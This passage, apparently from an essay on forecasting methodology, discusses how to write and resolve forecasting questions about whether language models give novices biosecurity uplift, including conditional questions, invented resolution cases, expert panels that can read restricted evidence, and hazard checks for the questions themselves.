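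Metaculus can link questions this way with what it calls conditional pairs. If the first event doesn't happen, the platform annuls the forecast that assumed it would. With the numbers above, forecasts on the third question have only a 42% chance (0.60 × 0.70) of being scored, so forecasters may put less effort into them.

A conditional forecast can still be useful when forecasters are wrong about whether or when the condition will be met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Most experts expected those capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test.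 A reader who thinks the experts were wrong about the timing can replace their dates and keep the 1.5% estimate.

### Four invented endings

In each of these cases, assume that no other relevant study or statement appears by the end of 2028.

| What happens | Rewritten question | Manifold uplift market |
|---|---|---|
| A developer "cannot rule out" that its model doubles novices' success | NO | Stays open, since developers are not on its list |
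| An evaluator reports "substantial uplift" but redacts the success rates | Ambiguous | YES only if the evaluator is a listed body and its wording is strong enough |
| An agency confirms that it finished a trial, then publishes nothing | Ambiguous | Stays open |
| A legislator describes a classified test | NO | Unclear |

The developer in the first case bases its statement on automated tests and on experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. Clause 4 excludes the statement's wording, and the developer hasn't mentioned a trial with novices, so no known study has a missing result. If the developer had based the same statement on a finished trial but kept the success rates private, the question would resolve as Ambiguous.

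In the second case, the evaluator has examined each participant's results from a trial that ended in October 2027. Its conclusion could describe a ratio of 1.6 or 6, and the public can't tell which. The question would resolve as YES if the evaluator added one sentence: "The result met both parts of clause 2, and nothing we removed could change that." If it does so in 2030, the platform changes the resolution and scores everyone's forecasts.

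The third case resolves as Ambiguous only because the agency confirmed that it had run a trial with novices. A developer's remark that the government had reviewed its model, such as Sam Altman's about Astra, would not be enough, because a review need not include such a trial. If researchers had registered the agency's trial in time, the linked questions would work better here than the rewritten one. The first linked question would resolve as YES, the second as NO, and only the third would go unscored, so forecasters who had expected the agency to stay silent would get credit.

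The legislator's case is the least satisfying. Suppose she says at a hearing that beginners with a chatbot did "three times better" in a secret government laboratory test. She may be right, and a reader should probably raise his estimate of uplift. But she is repeating a briefing, and "three times better" could refer to average scores or to the number of people who finished. Clause 6 excludes second-hand accounts, so the question resolves as NO, which is correct because no listed source reported a doubling. If the agency confirms that the trial took place but won't discuss it, the question resolves as Ambiguous instead. The Manifold market's rules accept legislative testimony about an attack or a foiled attempt but don't mention testimony about a test, so its creator would have to decide whether the remark shows that an official exercise "demonstrates" uplift.

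### A panel that can read the evidence

A platform could settle the last three cases more informatively by appointing a panel of experts with access to the restricted evidence, which the proposed volunteer council would lack. The panel would read the study, apply the eight clauses and publish only YES, NO or "cannot say".

Metaculus doesn't let question writers give resolution authority to other community members, so the platform would have to appoint the panel as one of its Resolution Councils. It reserves those for questions it thinks could be among the top 1% in impact. If a council member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a substitute, but a substitute without a clearance or a confidentiality agreement could not read the study. The question should therefore name reserve members who already have access.

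The answer "cannot say" needs a strict definition. If developers allow it only in place of a YES, readers will soon take it to mean YES. The holder of the findings therefore needs to agree beforehand that the panel may publish any of the three answers. The panel would then use "cannot say" only if the study doesn't address the question, the holder refuses to show it essential data, or its members can't agree.

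Appeals are difficult because a forecaster who thinks the panel made a mistake can't read the study to find it. Metaculus's competition rules let it decide final resolutions "at its sole discretion", but when the sources are public, anyone can point to a sentence that the administrator overlooked. The panel could publish its answer to each clause, but this might reveal too much. If it announced that a study had failed only on statistical significance, readers would know that the observed ratio was at least two.

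A second panel could review the same evidence without knowing the first panel's answer. Suppose each panel is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. If the platform published an answer only when they agreed, about 1.2% of its answers would be wrong instead of 10%, but the 18% of questions on which they disagreed would get no answer. As with outside evaluators, some mistakes would probably coincide, so the real gain would be smaller.

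Forecasters also need to know how a panel will interpret the rules. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* lists unpredictable arbiter decisions as a drawback for forecasters. Before a question opens, the panel could publish reasoned decisions on public studies, starting with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and on invented cases like the four above. It could explain those decisions fully because they involve no restricted evidence.

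### Checking the question for hazards

A question can itself be hazardous. A moderator can check for the main problems before approving it:

- **Detail.** The text should not name a pathogen, technique or workflow unless the question would make no sense without it.
- **Series.** The moderator should read it alongside similar questions, because many narrow answers together could show an attacker where to look.
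- **Harmful acts.** Nobody should be able to win by attacking someone, stealing a file or breaking a confidentiality agreement.
- **Proof.** The resolver should be able to settle it from a plain statement, so that nobody has a reason to publish a protocol.
- **Comments.** Forecasters should not post hazardous details to support their arguments, and moderators should be able to delete such posts without explaining what was dangerous about them.

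The Manifold uplift market does well on the first check because it covers CBRN threats in general. It does less well on the third because a foiled attack can resolve it as YES. The play money at stake is very unlikely to motivate anyone, but Metaculus asks writers to imagine stakes high enough to do so, though it allows exceptions for questions of wide public interest.

Clause 6 tells the resolver to ignore leaks, so a leak alone can't change the resolution. However, an employee who had forecast YES could still leak a result in the hope of forcing her company to confirm it. Ignoring an official confirmation would make the resolution absurd, so the platform has to reduce the incentive to leak instead. It could offer only points, keep the question out of tournaments with cash prizes, and bar anyone who has seen an unpublished study from forecasting on the question.
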